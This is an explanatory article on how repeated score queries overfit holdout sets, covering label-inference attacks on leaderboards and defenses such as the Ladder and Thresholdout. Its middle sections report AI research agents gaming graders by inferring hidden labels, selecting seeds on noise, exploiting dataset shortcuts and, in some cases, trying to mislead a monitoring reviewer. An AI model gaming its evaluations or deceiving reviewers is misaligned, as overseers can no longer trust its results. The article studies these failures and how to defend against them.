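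The weighted vote does better than single changes when queries are scarce. The table gives the expected scores on 1,000 coin-flip labels. With single changes, every untested prediction remains a random guess.

| Queries before the final submission | Single changes | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 54% |
| 100 | 55% | 62% |
| 500 | 75% | 76% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 84% |

Blum and Hardt simulated their attack on a competition with 12,000 labels, 4,000 of which determined the public score. The attack substantially improved the public score, but the final submission did no better than chance on the other 8,000 labels. The attacker didn't need to know which labels counted towards the public score.

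Feldman and colleagues point out that the weights in their attack are essentially those of AdaBoost, a standard method for combining many weak classifiers into a stronger one. A team that combines its best-scoring models is therefore running a milder version of the attack, even if it only wants a better model. Some of the gain in its score may be real, since combining models often helps, but the team needs a fresh holdout to tell how much.

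### Most of the attack needs no feedback

An attacker can also get this gain without random guesses. *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (Acharya and Suresh, 2019) divides the items into blocks. With 1,000 binary items, an attacker could use 100 blocks of ten. The first query answers "no" everywhere, and each later query switches one more block to "yes". The change in the score shows whether that block contains more yeses or noes, and the final submission gives every item in the block its more common label. If the labels are coin flips, the more common label covers an average of 6.2 items per block, so 101 queries produce a score of about 62%, the same as the weighted vote. With blocks of one item, this becomes the single-change method.

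The attacker can write all 101 queries, or all the random guesses, before seeing any score. Only the final submission depends on the feedback. Acharya and Suresh show that choosing each query based on earlier scores adds almost nothing to the largest possible gain. An organizer who releases all the scores in one batch will therefore not stop the attack if participants can then submit once more on the same items.

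### More classes and better starting models

Luck has less effect on tests with many classes. With m equally likely classes, a random guess is right with probability 1/m, and the number of right answers out of n varies by only about √(n/m). A submission chosen without feedback therefore rarely scores far above 1/m. Feldman and colleagues combine this fact with a count of the possible score histories, as in the earlier bound for adaptive reuse, to prove a limit on what any attack can gain. For k queries, up to about n/m, the gain is at most on the order of √(k/(mn)), apart from a logarithmic factor. Acharya and Suresh's block method comes within a logarithmic factor of this limit, so the number of queries needed for a given gain grows roughly in proportion to the number of classes.

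Feldman and colleagues attacked ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark with 50,000 test images and 1,000 classes. They started from a standard model with about 75% accuracy, and their best attack raised the score by about 3 points with 5,000 queries. A weighted vote with the same number of queries would gain about 12 points on 50,000 binary labels set by coin flips.

The attack needed the model's own predictions to do this well. It concentrated on images where the model was unsure and considered only the classes the model ranked highest. If the right answer is almost always one of the top two, the problem is close to a binary one. Feldman and colleagues suggest reading n as the number of items still hard to classify and m as the number of plausible labels for each. A strong optimizer may therefore need far fewer queries than a test of that size would otherwise require. If it is already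 certain of 800 answers on a 1,000-item binary test, it can find the rest with about 200 changes, made one at a time.

### Log-loss can encode several labels at once

Accuracy only counts right answers. Many competitions instead use log-loss, which requires participants to submit a probability for each class. The grader takes the natural logarithm of the probability that a submission gave to each item's true class, averages these values and reverses the sign. A lower loss is better, and a submission that gives every true class a probability of 1 gets a loss of 0.

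A single log-loss value can reveal the labels of several items at once. An attacker can choose a different probability for each item so that every combination of labels produces a different total. Similarly, if a closed bag may contain any combination of four objects weighing 1, 2, 4 and 8 grams, and its contents weigh 11 grams, it must hold the objects weighing 1, 2 and 8 grams.

Whitehill (2017), in *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*, used reported scores to recover the hidden labels in a Kaggle competition on cervical cancer screening. In the first stage, participants had to sort 512 test images into three classes, and Kaggle reported the log-loss on all of them up to five times a day. Whitehill mostly tested six images at a time. He assigned equal probabilities to the three classes for every image not yet tested, so its contribution to the loss was known.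 A computer then compared the remaining loss with the loss that each of the 729 possible labelings of the six images would produce. After 98 queries, or about 20 days at the permitted rate, Whitehill had all 512 labels and a loss of 0.00000. He tied with several others for fourth place out of 848 without training a classifier or downloading the images.

The second stage added new test images, but the leaderboard still used the original 512, so Whitehill kept his perfect score for about two weeks. The final ranking used the whole test set. Three quarters of those images had never contributed to a score, so he could only assign equal probabilities to the classes for them, and he fell to 225th place.

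In theory, one query can reveal a whole answer key. *On Primes, Log-Loss Scores and (No) Privacy* (Aggarwal, Xu and colleagues, 2020) proves this for a grader that reports log-loss with unlimited precision. One of its methods assigns each item a different prime number, and Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2021) give a simpler form in *Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores*. The attacker converts the score into the product of the primes for all items labelled 1. In their example with the primes 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11, the product is 165, or 3 × 5 × 11, so the second, third and fifth items have label 1. No other combination fits, because every whole number has only one prime factorization.

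The 2021 paper shows that an attacker who knows a limit on the error can recover the hidden labels from a single noisy score. The attacker chooses probabilities that keep the possible scores further apart than the noise can move them. This requires enormous numbers and a search whose length grows exponentially with the number of labels. At limited precision, a faster method needs on the order of N/log N queries for N labels, plus an additional number that increases with the noise.

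Real graders report too few digits for one query to reveal all the labels in a large test set. A single score would need about 300 accurate decimal digits to identify 1,000 balanced binary labels. Graders also often keep probabilities away from 0 and 1, typically with a minimum of 10⁻¹⁵, which limits the log loss to 34.5. A loss in that range, reported to five decimal places, has about 3.5 million possible values, so it carries at most 22 bits. Whitehill obtained about 8 bits per query and could not find probabilities that would reliably distinguish the possible labelings of seven images at once.

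The 2020 paper estimates that one query per 90 binary labels would be enough if the grader returned both log-loss and AUC, another common score, to 15 digits. The estimate comes from counting the possible pairs of scores. This shows that an attacker needs at least roughly that many queries, but it doesn't show that there is a method that needs so few.

### What AUC reveals

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen positive item a higher value than a randomly chosen negative one. It depends only on the order of the submitted values, so an attacker cannot give each item its own weight, as they can with log-loss.

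A single AUC can determine the hidden labels. *Exploiting an Oracle that Reports AUC Scores in Machine Learning Contests* (Whitehill, 2015) gives an example in which a contestant assigns four items the values 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.4 and receives an AUC of 0.75. That score is possible only if the first and third items are positive and the other two are negative. A perfect AUC of 1 would have revealed less, because three labelings could produce it.

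On larger sets, a contestant with a good classifier can work out the labels at the two ends of the ranking. Whitehill's example has 45 negative and 55 positive items, and the contestant knows these numbers. They form 2,475 pairs of one negative and one positive item, and an AUC of 0.985 means that the classifier ranks about 37 of these pairs in the wrong order. If one of the seven lowest-ranked items were positive, at least 38 negative items would rank above it, and each would form a wrongly ordered pair with it. That exceeds 37, so all seven must be negative. By the same reasoning, the 17 highest-ranked items must be positive, so one score reveals 24 labels. The contestant may already have predicted these correctly, but can now be certain of them and use them as extra training data.

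One AUC score generally leaves many possible labels for the other items. Whitehill proves that the number of labelings consistent with a given AUC strictly between 0 and 1 grows exponentially with the size of the test set. Averaging over all of these labelings slightly improved his predictions on 16 items, but the computation is impractical on large sets. According to Aggarwal and colleagues, a 2019 paper by Whitehill shows how to avoid this difficulty with repeated queries, recovering every label with at most two AUC queries per item.

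The number of possible values sets a minimum for each metric. The limits below are for a test with 500 positive and 500 negative items, when the attacker knows these totals.

| Score returned | Possible values | Most bits per query | Fewest queries for all labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact accuracy | 1,001 | 10 | About 100 |
| Exact AUC | 250,001 | 18 | About 56 |
| Log-loss to five decimals, probabilities of at least 10⁻¹⁵ | 3.5 million | 22 | About 46 |

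These limits differ less than the practical attacks do. Log-loss helps an attacker mainly by making labels easy to decode, since a computer can test a few items at a time by trying every combination.

### What rounding, subsets and hidden order prevent

Rounding accuracy to the nearest whole percent doesn't stop an optimizer from inferring individual answers. It only adds the queries needed to find a rounding boundary. On a 1,000-item test, one item changes accuracy by a tenth of a point, which rounding usually hides. But 504 right answers are reported as 50% and 505 as 51%. An optimizer that has found this boundary can start from 504 and change its answer to one item at a time. The reported score rises to 51% only if the change adds a right answer.

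Rounding has even less effect on the random-guess attack. Blum and Hardt show that the attack still works if each reported score is within 1/√n of the exact one, which is 3.2 percentage points for 1,000 items. With Kaggle's rounding to five decimal places, it would work on test sets of up to ten billion items. Rounding coarse enough to interfere with it would also hide real improvements of several points. More selective release rules include the Ladder, which reports a new score only if it beats the previous best by a margin, and Thresholdout, which adds noise.

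Log-loss attacks are more sensitive to rounding because they rely on small differences between scores. Whitehill simulated a three-class test of 2,048 items in which only a fixed, hidden subset of 512 counted toward the score. The attacker tested four items per query and inferred 93.6% of the labels correctly when the grader reported five decimal places, 78.7% with four, 59.4% with three, 47.8% with two and 38.8% with one. Guessing would get 33.3%. The attacker used the same probabilities at every level of rounding, so an attack designed for coarse scores might do better.

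Whitehill's simulation also shows that scoring only a hidden subset of the test items is weak protection. The attacker can change the probabilities for one item, and if the loss changes, that item is in the subset. An attacker who changes yes-or-no predictions one at a time wastes queries on items outside the subset, but the random-guess attack doesn't, because every submission covers the whole test.

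Scoring a fixed subset keeps the other labels secret, which is why Whitehill's rank collapsed when Kaggle scored the full set. Drawing a new random subset for every query loses this protection, because every item eventually contributes to some score, but it does add noise. If each score uses a random 500 of 1,000 binary items, the sampling error is as large as the differences that the weighted vote relies on, so the attacker needs about twice as many queries for the same gain. An honest optimizer has to work with the same noise.

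Limiting the number of queries restricts all these attacks, but the limit has to apply to the combined queries of everyone working together. Whitehill warned in 2015 that contestants could get around a daily limit by registering several accounts.

**Hiding the inputs and their order.** All the attacks so far assume that the optimizer can choose an answer for each item. If it submits a list of predictions, it can do this by position even when the questions are hidden. Shuffling the items before each query prevents this, because the third prediction, for example, no longer always belongs to the same item.

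Shuffling the hidden inputs does not help when the optimizer submits a program that the grader runs on them. The program receives each input, so it can assign inputs to arbitrary groups by their content and give each group its own answer, without the optimizer ever seeing an input. An input falls in the same group whatever its position. Acharya and Suresh prove that their attacks still work in this setting if no two inputs are identical, with gains smaller by only a constant factor.

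Hiding the inputs prevents labelling by hand. It also keeps the optimizer from turning answers it recovers from the scores into new training examples, because it can't match those answers to their questions.

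## What happened when AI research agents got only a score on hidden labels?

In April 2026, a team at Anthropic gave nine AI agents an open research problem. The team kept the test labels on a remote server and returned only a score for each set of predictions, as Wen, Qiu and colleagues explain in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. The agents far outscored the human baseline. They also raised their scores in ways the team had not foreseen, including by recovering some of the hidden labels.

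### The task and its score

The problem was weak-to-strong supervision, in which a capable model learns from a less capable one. A small model, the teacher, labels a set of examples, and a larger model, the student, trains on those labels without seeing the true ones. The teacher makes mistakes, and the aim is to find a training method that makes the student better than the teacher. Researchers study it because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Here the teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student had 4 billion, and both came from the Qwen family of open models.

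The score, called performance gap recovered (PGR), places the student between two reference points:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy),

where the ceiling is the accuracy of the same student trained on the true labels. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means it has reached the ceiling. If the teacher gets 60% right and the ceiling is 80%, a student that gets 75% right has a PGR of 0.75.

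Dividing by the gap also magnifies noise. If the test in this example has 1,000 items, the standard error of the student's accuracy is 1.4 percentage points, which becomes about 0.07 in PGR.

Wen and colleagues built three tasks with two possible answers per item: choosing the better of two chat replies, judging whether a solution to a mathematics problem is right, and judging whether a program is correct. Each task had two test sets. One resembled the training data, and the other was out of distribution, meaning it came from different datasets or contained harder problems. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on the chat task and reached a best PGR of 0.23.

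### What the agents could see

Each agent was a copy of Claude Opus 4.6 working in its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The researchers removed the labels of the training and test data from the sandboxes. An agent trained a student, predicted the test labels, sent its predictions to a remote interface and received a PGR. It could repeat this any number of times.

This setup resembles a Kaggle public leaderboard with no daily submission limit and no private leaderboard. The agents could read the test inputs because they made the predictions themselves. They also shared findings and code through a forum, so all nine could use a score that one agent received.

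After five days and 800 combined agent-hours, the best PGR on the chat task was 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. The researchers had given each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Without these directions, the agents settled on similar ideas and reached only about three times the human baseline, according to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026).

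Luck alone is unlikely to explain a rise from 0.23 to 0.97. With the standard error of 0.07 from the example above, the highest score among 1,000 equally good students would exceed their true PGR by about 0.2. But the agents had other ways to raise the score.

### Four ways to raise the score without solving the problem

Some agents exploited shortcuts in the datasets. On the mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and had the student always choose that answer. On the coding task, the researchers had collected programs from many language models so that no single model's style would reveal the labels. The agents learned to group the programs by the model that wrote them and identify which groups had more correct programs.

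The coding task was to predict whether a program was correct, which an agent can find out by running it. The agents wrote tests, ran the programs and used the results as their predictions, without involving the teacher or the student.

Both of these exploits also produce right answers on new items, so they don't necessarily create an overfitting gap. The score correctly measures the accuracy of the predictions, but it doesn't measure whether the student learned from a weak teacher. A final holdout from the same source would have confirmed the high score. Wen and colleagues found that methods relying on such patterns also scored well on the out-of-distribution test sets, so those sets didn't expose the shortcuts either.

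**In an extreme case, an agent picked random seeds by score.** A random seed fixes the chance elements of a training run, such as the order of the examples. The agent trained the same method with many seeds, kept the model with the best score, used it to train the next generation, and repeated the process. Some of the selected model's luck on the test items can carry over to the models trained with it, as it can when a loop builds on a lucky rewrite.

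The agents estimated how uncertain they were about each test item and picked the five most uncertain. They then recovered those five labels by changing one prediction at a time and comparing the PGRs. Knowing five labels might correct two or three predictions, which would raise the PGR by only 0.010 to 0.015 in the 1,000-item example, but unlimited submissions let an agent repeat the procedure.

All four exploits occurred even though the agents received only aggregate scores.

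| Exploit | What the agent needs | Effect of returning only a total score | What could block or expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset shortcuts | Patterns in the inputs | Little or none | New datasets without the pattern, or a review of the method |
| Executing code answers | The programs and a way to run them | None | A review of the method |
| Picking seeds by score | Many total scores | None | A final holdout |
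| Inferring labels | Score changes when one prediction changes | Slows it down | A final holdout, or a grader that runs the model itself |

Aggregate scoring made a difference only to label inference, since per-item results would have given away the whole answer key at once.

Hiding the test inputs would only partly solve the problem on the coding task. If agents had to submit a trained model for the grader to run, they could no longer execute the test programs, but they could still execute the training programs to get the true labels and train the student on them. The student's PGR would then approach 1 without help from the weak teacher, and only someone who examined the training method would notice.

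The researchers patched exploits as they discovered them, but the agents found new ones. Anthropic reports that the team detected and disqualified the hacked entries. Because the mathematics and coding tasks had many shortcuts, the researchers ran the main search on the chat task, which was harder to game, and used the other two only to test how well the results transferred.

### Why submission caps did little

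Wen and colleagues found that capping submissions to keep agents from probing the grader suppressed the exploits only when the cap was extremely tight, at around 10 submissions across hundreds of hours of research. Under any practical cap, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully and the same exploits reappeared. The researchers give no separate figures for the caps they tried.

Looser caps probably fail because some exploits need few submissions. An agent that has already scored its current predictions needs only five more submissions to infer five labels. Picking seeds by score also works with fewer submissions. Among equally good candidates, the best of 1,000 scores about 3.2 standard errors too high on average, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 10 about 1.5. Cutting submissions from 1,000 to 100 therefore removes less than a quarter of the false gain. Executing code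 answers takes only one submission, so a tight cap presumably helps by limiting the exploits that need repeated scores.

A cap of 10 scores would also remove most of the feedback that honest research needs. Over 300 hours, an agent would get one score every 30 hours on average, although a training run took less than two hours. Most experiments would go unscored, and the agent has no true labels to judge them with.

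### Did the gains hold on new data?

Wen and colleagues write that, with unlimited submissions, "essentially our test set is a validation set". The agents used its scores to choose methods and seeds, so it served as a scored holdout even though it was called a test set. The same is true of its out-of-distribution part, whose items also counted toward the scores. To find out how much of the 0.97 was real, the researchers needed data that had not influenced the search.

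The researchers applied two methods from the chat task to the mathematics and coding tasks, allowing changes to the settings but not adding or removing parts of a method. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, where it scored about twice the human baseline. The second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on coding. It relied heavily on the student's predictions before any training, which were much weaker for code.

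The score of 0.94 is good evidence that the best method does more than fit the chat labels, since lucky guesses about chat replies cannot help on mathematics problems. It is less clear how far the method generalizes, because the transfer tests used the same teacher and student as the original search, and any tuning guided by the new scores would have inflated them somewhat.

A trial on Anthropic's own Claude Sonnet 4 was less successful. The researchers applied one of the methods using the company's production training system and a dataset of preferences about helpful replies. The best configuration improved the held-out result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the winning method's effect vanished in production, and Anthropic's summary also calls the method the agents' most effective. But according to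 the technical report, the method tested had a PGR of 0.78 on the chat task, so the trial doesn't show how the method that scored 0.97 would have done.

The failure doesn't prove that the original score was inflated either, because the model, data and training system all changed at once. The method needs the untrained model to have clear preferences between two replies, and on the production data these were too weak to correct the labels. The researchers suspect they measured the preferences poorly, because they tried only a forced choice between A and B. They also think the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the models and datasets used to develop them.

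They recommend that future agents work on several domains and datasets during the search, and that researchers then test the resulting ideas on new datasets. A second set of unused items from the same source would reveal gains that came from lucky seeds or inferred labels, but a shortcut specific to the dataset would work on those items too.

### A stricter design for ten alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner put much of this advice into practice. They asked agents to train small open models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, complying with harmful requests, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. Each method the agents proposed had about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor.

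The agents optimized three to five safety benchmarks or benchmark subsets at once. For each one, the grader calculated the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share closed = (score − untrained model's score) / (1 − untrained model's score).

The main score was the geometric mean of these shares. If a method closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, its arithmetic mean would be 53%, but its geometric mean would be zero. Using the geometric mean made it harder to get a high score by exploiting one benchmark.

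The agents received a score for each benchmark, the geometric mean of those scores, and a pass or fail on whether the model had kept its general abilities. They did not see the test questions or answers, and they submitted a trained model for a separate grader to run, so they could not change predictions one at a time or label the test items themselves. Because the agents knew the names of the scored benchmarks and could search the web, the researchers used a private subset for scoring, and a monitoring model checked each method's code before training to reject any use of benchmark data.

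For each failure, the researchers also reserved a benchmark that the agents never saw, which had to test the same kind of misbehaviour on different material. For hallucination, it came from another dataset. For prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in the text it is processing, it switched from plain text to an agent using tools. For power seeking, it consisted of different games from a benchmark the agents had optimized on. The held-out data belonged to a separate user account, and the operating system let only the grader read it.

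Agents could still select on noise. A monitor flagged cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, and in 26 of these the agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. One of these reruns reached the top three for its failure, but it was not the method the researchers reported. In 10 cases the agent built training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in 8 it tried to mislead the reviewer. Some cases involved both.

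The count of 39 may be too low. The monitor used the same model as the agents, and *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that current research agents are not good enough at finding such hacks. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because the agents still tended to reveal it in their written reasoning.

### How much of the gain carried over?

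On the scored benchmarks, the share of the gap closed by the best methods ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking, where a model exploits a flawed measure of success. The top-ranked method for each of the ten failures also beat the untrained model on the reserved benchmark. If each method had only an even chance of coming out ahead, all ten would do so about once in 1,000 times. The result is strong evidence that the methods generally help, but it doesn't show by how much.

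The researchers then used the reserved benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to test further. They acknowledge that this made it a validation set for that choice, so they relied on another test, Petri, whose results had not influenced the choice of method in these runs. In Petri, one AI model holds a conversation designed to provoke misbehaviour and another rates the result. The chosen methods beat the untrained models on almost every failure and conversation length, and also did so on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

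For two failures, the researchers audited methods from across the rankings. The ratings below run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer.

| Method's rank on the scored benchmarks | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| 1st percentile | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Around the median | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The winning method for deception closed about 82% of the gap on the scored benchmarks but only about 28% of the distance to a perfect audit rating. For prompt injection, the figures were 79% and 86%. The scales differ, so this comparison is rough, but the gains seem to have carried over to the audit much better for prompt injection than for deception.

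In both cases, nearly all the improvement in the audit had appeared by the middle of the ranking. Some of the winner's remaining lead on the scored benchmarks may be luck. Chen, Wen and Kirchner offer other possible reasons: there may be nothing more to learn from the benchmarks, small models may have little room left to improve, or returns may be diminishing. Four methods per failure are too few to tell which of these explanations are right.

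Using several benchmarks seems to have mattered. When one team optimized a single prompt-injection benchmark, its winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark and 69.4% on the reserved one. On the two other benchmarks that the main run had scored, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and did worse than the untrained model on the other (−11.9%). A researcher who checked only the reserved benchmark would have concluded that the method generalized well. Three larger teams each optimized one jailbreak benchmark, and their winning methods showed almost no average improvement on the benchmarks they had not optimized.

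The check on general abilities was also too weak to rule out moderate harm. It rejected a method only if the model's score was clearly below the untrained model's, and with 200 to 300 items per test, a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points could pass. On a test of following instructions, the reported methods scored lower than the untrained model for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each drop could be noise by itself, but the consistent pattern suggests that the methods did weaken instruction following.

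The study also included a trial on a production model, in which Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 over about 60 hours. Training on the best set closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. The agent optimized the Petri score itself in this trial, so the 65% comes from a scored holdout, and the researchers had no untouched audit to confirm it.

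### The comparison with human researchers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. For jailbreaks, the agents closed 67% of the gap and the best human idea closed 10%. For sycophancy, the agents closed 26% and the best human idea closed 12%.

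The people and the agents worked under very different conditions. Each person had up to eight hours to write a proposal, received no scores and could not revise their ideas. The researchers then implemented each proposal and trained it with three random seeds. The agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so selection on noise also inflates it. The researchers say they do not treat this as a direct comparison, and that scientists at leading AI companies might have produced stronger ideas with more time, resources and incentive.

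The April comparison was closer because the human researchers could tune their methods over seven days. But two people adjusting four existing methods explored far fewer possibilities than nine agents with a combined 800 hours.

Another experiment suggests that feedback mattered more than the initial idea. The researchers started 30 new agent runs from the human proposals and compared them with 30 runs where the agents chose their own direction. Both groups reached similar scores on the benchmarks they were optimizing.

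## How can scores be released so that a holdout survives many queries?

Releasing less than the exact score reduces what the optimizer learns about the holdout, which limits how far it can overfit. A simple way to calculate the limit is to count the bits the optimizer receives.

### Counting the bits

Suppose the grader's replies over a whole loop fit into a string of b bits. Everything else the optimizer uses, such as the development set and its own random choices, is independent of the holdout. Its final candidate therefore depends on the held-out items only through the string. As in the earlier count of score histories, the union bound has to cover every candidate that could result, and b bits allow at most 2ᵇ of them:

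P(|score − true accuracy| > ε) ≤ 2 · 2ᵇ · exp(−2ε²n).

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives ε = √((ln 40 + b · ln 2) / (2n)). For a holdout of 10,000 items, the margin is ±1.4 points if the optimizer receives no information, ±2.3 after 10 bits, ±6.0 after 100 and ±18.7 after 1,000. An exact accuracy on 10,000 items carries up to 13.3 bits, so 100 bits are enough for seven exact scores or 100 yes-or-no answers.

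Dwork and colleagues call this the description-length approach and prove a more general form. If an error has probability β for any candidate fixed in advance, its probability for a candidate chosen after b bits of feedback is at most 2ᵇ · β. This bound holds however the optimizer uses the replies, so it covers deliberate attacks too.

Yes-or-no answers reveal even less when nearly all of them are the same. Dwork and colleagues use this in a method called SparseValidate, which lets the optimizer ask any yes-or-no question about the holdout, such as whether a candidate's holdout accuracy is more than five points below its development accuracy. The grader stops answering after a set number of questions or a set number of yeses. With 1,000 questions and at most ten yeses, there are about 2.7 × 10²³ possible sequences of answers, or 78 bits. The margin on 10,000 items is then ±5.4 points, compared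 with ±18.7 without the limit on yeses.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competition leaderboards, where most submissions don't improve on the best one. They describe it in terms of loss, but it works the same way with accuracy:

1. The grader chooses a step size η, such as two percentage points.
2. It computes each new candidate's score on the holdout without revealing it.
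3. If the score beats the last published best by more than η, the grader rounds it to the nearest multiple of η and publishes it as the new best.
4. Otherwise, it returns the old best again.

Here are five submissions scored on 1,000 items with a step of two points.

| Submission | Score on the holdout | Needed for a new release | Score returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.3% | Any score | 70% |
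| 2 | 71.1% | Above 72% | 70% |
| 3 | 72.9% | Above 72% | 72% |
| 4 | 65.0% | Above 74% | 72% |
| 5 | 74.3% | Above 74% | 74% |

Submission 2 was slightly better than its predecessor and submission 4 was much worse, but the optimizer learns only that neither was a clear improvement. Changing one answer at a time usually reveals nothing, because it moves the score by only 0.1 points. The optimizer also can't keep testing items at one rounding boundary, because each successful crossing raises the boundary by about a step.

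The Ladder doesn't promise an accurate score for every candidate. It promises that the published score stays close to the true accuracy of the best candidate so far. Blum and Hardt define the leaderboard error as the largest distance between these two figures at any point in the contest. For k submissions and n items, they prove that a suitable step size keeps it to the order of

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3).

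The proof counts the bits needed to record all the replies. The published score can rise only about 1/η times, so the record needs only the time and value of each rise. Blum and Hardt show that (1/η + 2) · log₂(4k/η) bits are enough for k submissions. With a step of five points (η = 0.05) and 1,000 submissions, that is 358 bits, compared with about 13,300 for 1,000 exact scores on 10,000 items.

A smaller step η makes the published score more precise but allows more releases, which can add overfitting error on the order of √(log k / (ηn)). Setting this error equal to η gives η³ ≈ log k / n, which explains the cube root.

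On 10,000 items with a step of five points, the error is guaranteed to be at most about 16 points for 1,000 submissions and 19 for a million. These bounds are wide but grow very slowly. With exact scores, the random-guess attack described earlier can produce an error that grows with √k.

Blum and Hardt also show that no release rule can guarantee an error below the order of (log k / n)^(1/2), even if all the candidates are fixed in advance. Suppose k candidates all have a true accuracy of 50% except one that is slightly better. A sufficiently accurate leaderboard would reveal the better one, but n items contain enough information to identify it only if its advantage is at least of this order. Halving the error therefore takes at least four times as many items, while the Ladder's guarantee requires about eight times as many. Blum and Hardt leave open whether a better rule or a better proof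 could close this gap.

### Tests of the Ladder

The right step size is hard to choose before a competition starts, so Blum and Hardt tested a version that sets it automatically. The grader compares the new candidate with the best one item by item and requires an improvement of more than one standard error of the difference. For example, if their scores differ on 10% of 3,600 items, the new candidate must score about half a percentage point higher. The test is lenient, since an equally good candidate would pass about 15% of the time. Blum and Hardt call it a heuristic because it ignores both adaptive reuse and the number of times the grader applies it.

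They ran their random-guess attack against this version. Since the Ladder doesn't reveal most scores, the attacker combined only the submissions that had raised the published best. The final score was no higher than the best score expected by luck from the same number of random submissions. Among 1,000 random scores, only seven or eight on average set a new record, so the attacker has few useful submissions to combine.

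*Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (Zheng, 2015) describes a different attack that defeats the automatic version. The attacker starts with a list of answers that is half yes and half no, then swaps one yes with one no in each submission. On 1,000 items, correcting one answer raises the score by 0.1 points, which equals the required margin but doesn't exceed it, so the grader doesn't release the new score. Correcting two answers at once raises the score by 0.2 points, while the margin rises only to about 0.14, so the grader releases the new score. If the labels are coin flips, a quarter of the swaps correct both answers, and 500 swaps of separate pairs would raise the score from 50% to about 75%. A fixed step of two points would block this attack because no single swap could raise the score that much.

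Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 submissions by 200 teams from a Kaggle competition on photo quality. The competition had 3,600 public and 8,400 private test items. The automatic Ladder produced almost the same rankings as Kaggle's exact scores. Among the top ten, two teams swapped places on the private leaderboard, and three changed places on the public one. After correction for multiple tests, the top submission differed significantly from only two of the next nine, so the data could not resolve changes this small.

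The replay shows that the Ladder would have done little harm to the rankings. It is weaker evidence of the Ladder's benefits, because this competition had little overfitting to prevent. The participants also saw Kaggle's exact scores while they worked, so the replay can't show whether they would have built equally good models with less feedback.

### Several accounts for one optimizer

The Ladder's guarantee assumes each optimizer has one account. Zheng extends the proof to M accounts, with an error on the order of (M · log k / n)^(1/3), so ten accounts require ten times as many items for the same guarantee. On 10,000 items with 1,000 submissions, his formula gives an error of about 12 points for one account and 25 for ten. If a participant uses a new account for every submission, the Ladder gives no protection, because it always releases an account's first score. In Zheng's simulation of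 this attack on 1,000 labels, random guesses raised the score from 50% to about 80% within 1,000 submissions.

The same problem arises when several AI agents share what they learn, as the nine in Anthropic's first study did. Giving each agent its own Ladder would have been like giving one optimizer nine accounts. A single Ladder for the whole group avoids this. For competitions, Blum and Hardt suggest running one Ladder for each rank instead of one for each team, so organizers don't need to know who owns which account.

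Publishing only ranks does not solve the problem either. In another of Zheng's attacks, a participant with two accounts submits a list of answers from one account, then changes one answer and submits the new list from the other. If the second account moves ahead, the change was right and the participant keeps it. Otherwise, the old answer was right. Repeating this eventually gives a perfect score, even though the leaderboard shows no scores. Zheng concludes that a leaderboard must treat participants with nearly equal scores as tied.

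### Thresholdout

The Ladder compares a candidate with earlier candidates. Thresholdout, by Dwork and colleagues, instead compares a candidate's average result on the development set with its average on the holdout. It can check any average between 0 and 1, such as an accuracy. The designers choose a threshold T, a noise level and a budget B, and the grader handles each query as follows:

1. If the budget is spent, it returns nothing.
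2. Otherwise, it compares the gap between the two averages with T plus some random noise.
3. If the gap is smaller, it returns the development average.
4. If the gap is larger, it returns the holdout average plus noise and reduces the budget by one.

Suppose the threshold is four points and the noise is small. A candidate that scores 82% on the development set and 80.5% on the holdout gets the reply 82%. The optimizer could have calculated that score itself, so the reply reveals only that the holdout roughly agrees. A candidate that scores 91% on the development set and 80% on the holdout gets a reply near 80%, which reveals that it has overfitted the development set. The noise in the comparison makes it harder to find the exact threshold by trial and error.

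The noise comes from *differential privacy*, a method for publishing statistics about a group without exposing any one person's data. A procedure is differentially private with parameter α if replacing any single record changes the probability of each possible output by a factor of at most e^α, which for small α is a relative change of at most about α.

A private grader also limits overfitting. If someone had replaced one holdout item with a fresh one before the loop began, the optimizer would have been almost as likely to arrive at the same candidate, so that candidate cannot be fitted closely to the original item. On average, it does about as well on that item as on one the grader never used. This holds for every item, so the average overfitting gap is at most e^α − 1, or about five points for α = 0.05.

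The guarantee covers any optimizer, because anything calculated only from private replies is also private. Dwork and colleagues can therefore treat the grader and optimizer as one private procedure, without knowing how the optimizer chooses its next candidate. They also prove that large gaps are unlikely, which is a stronger result than a limit on the average gap.

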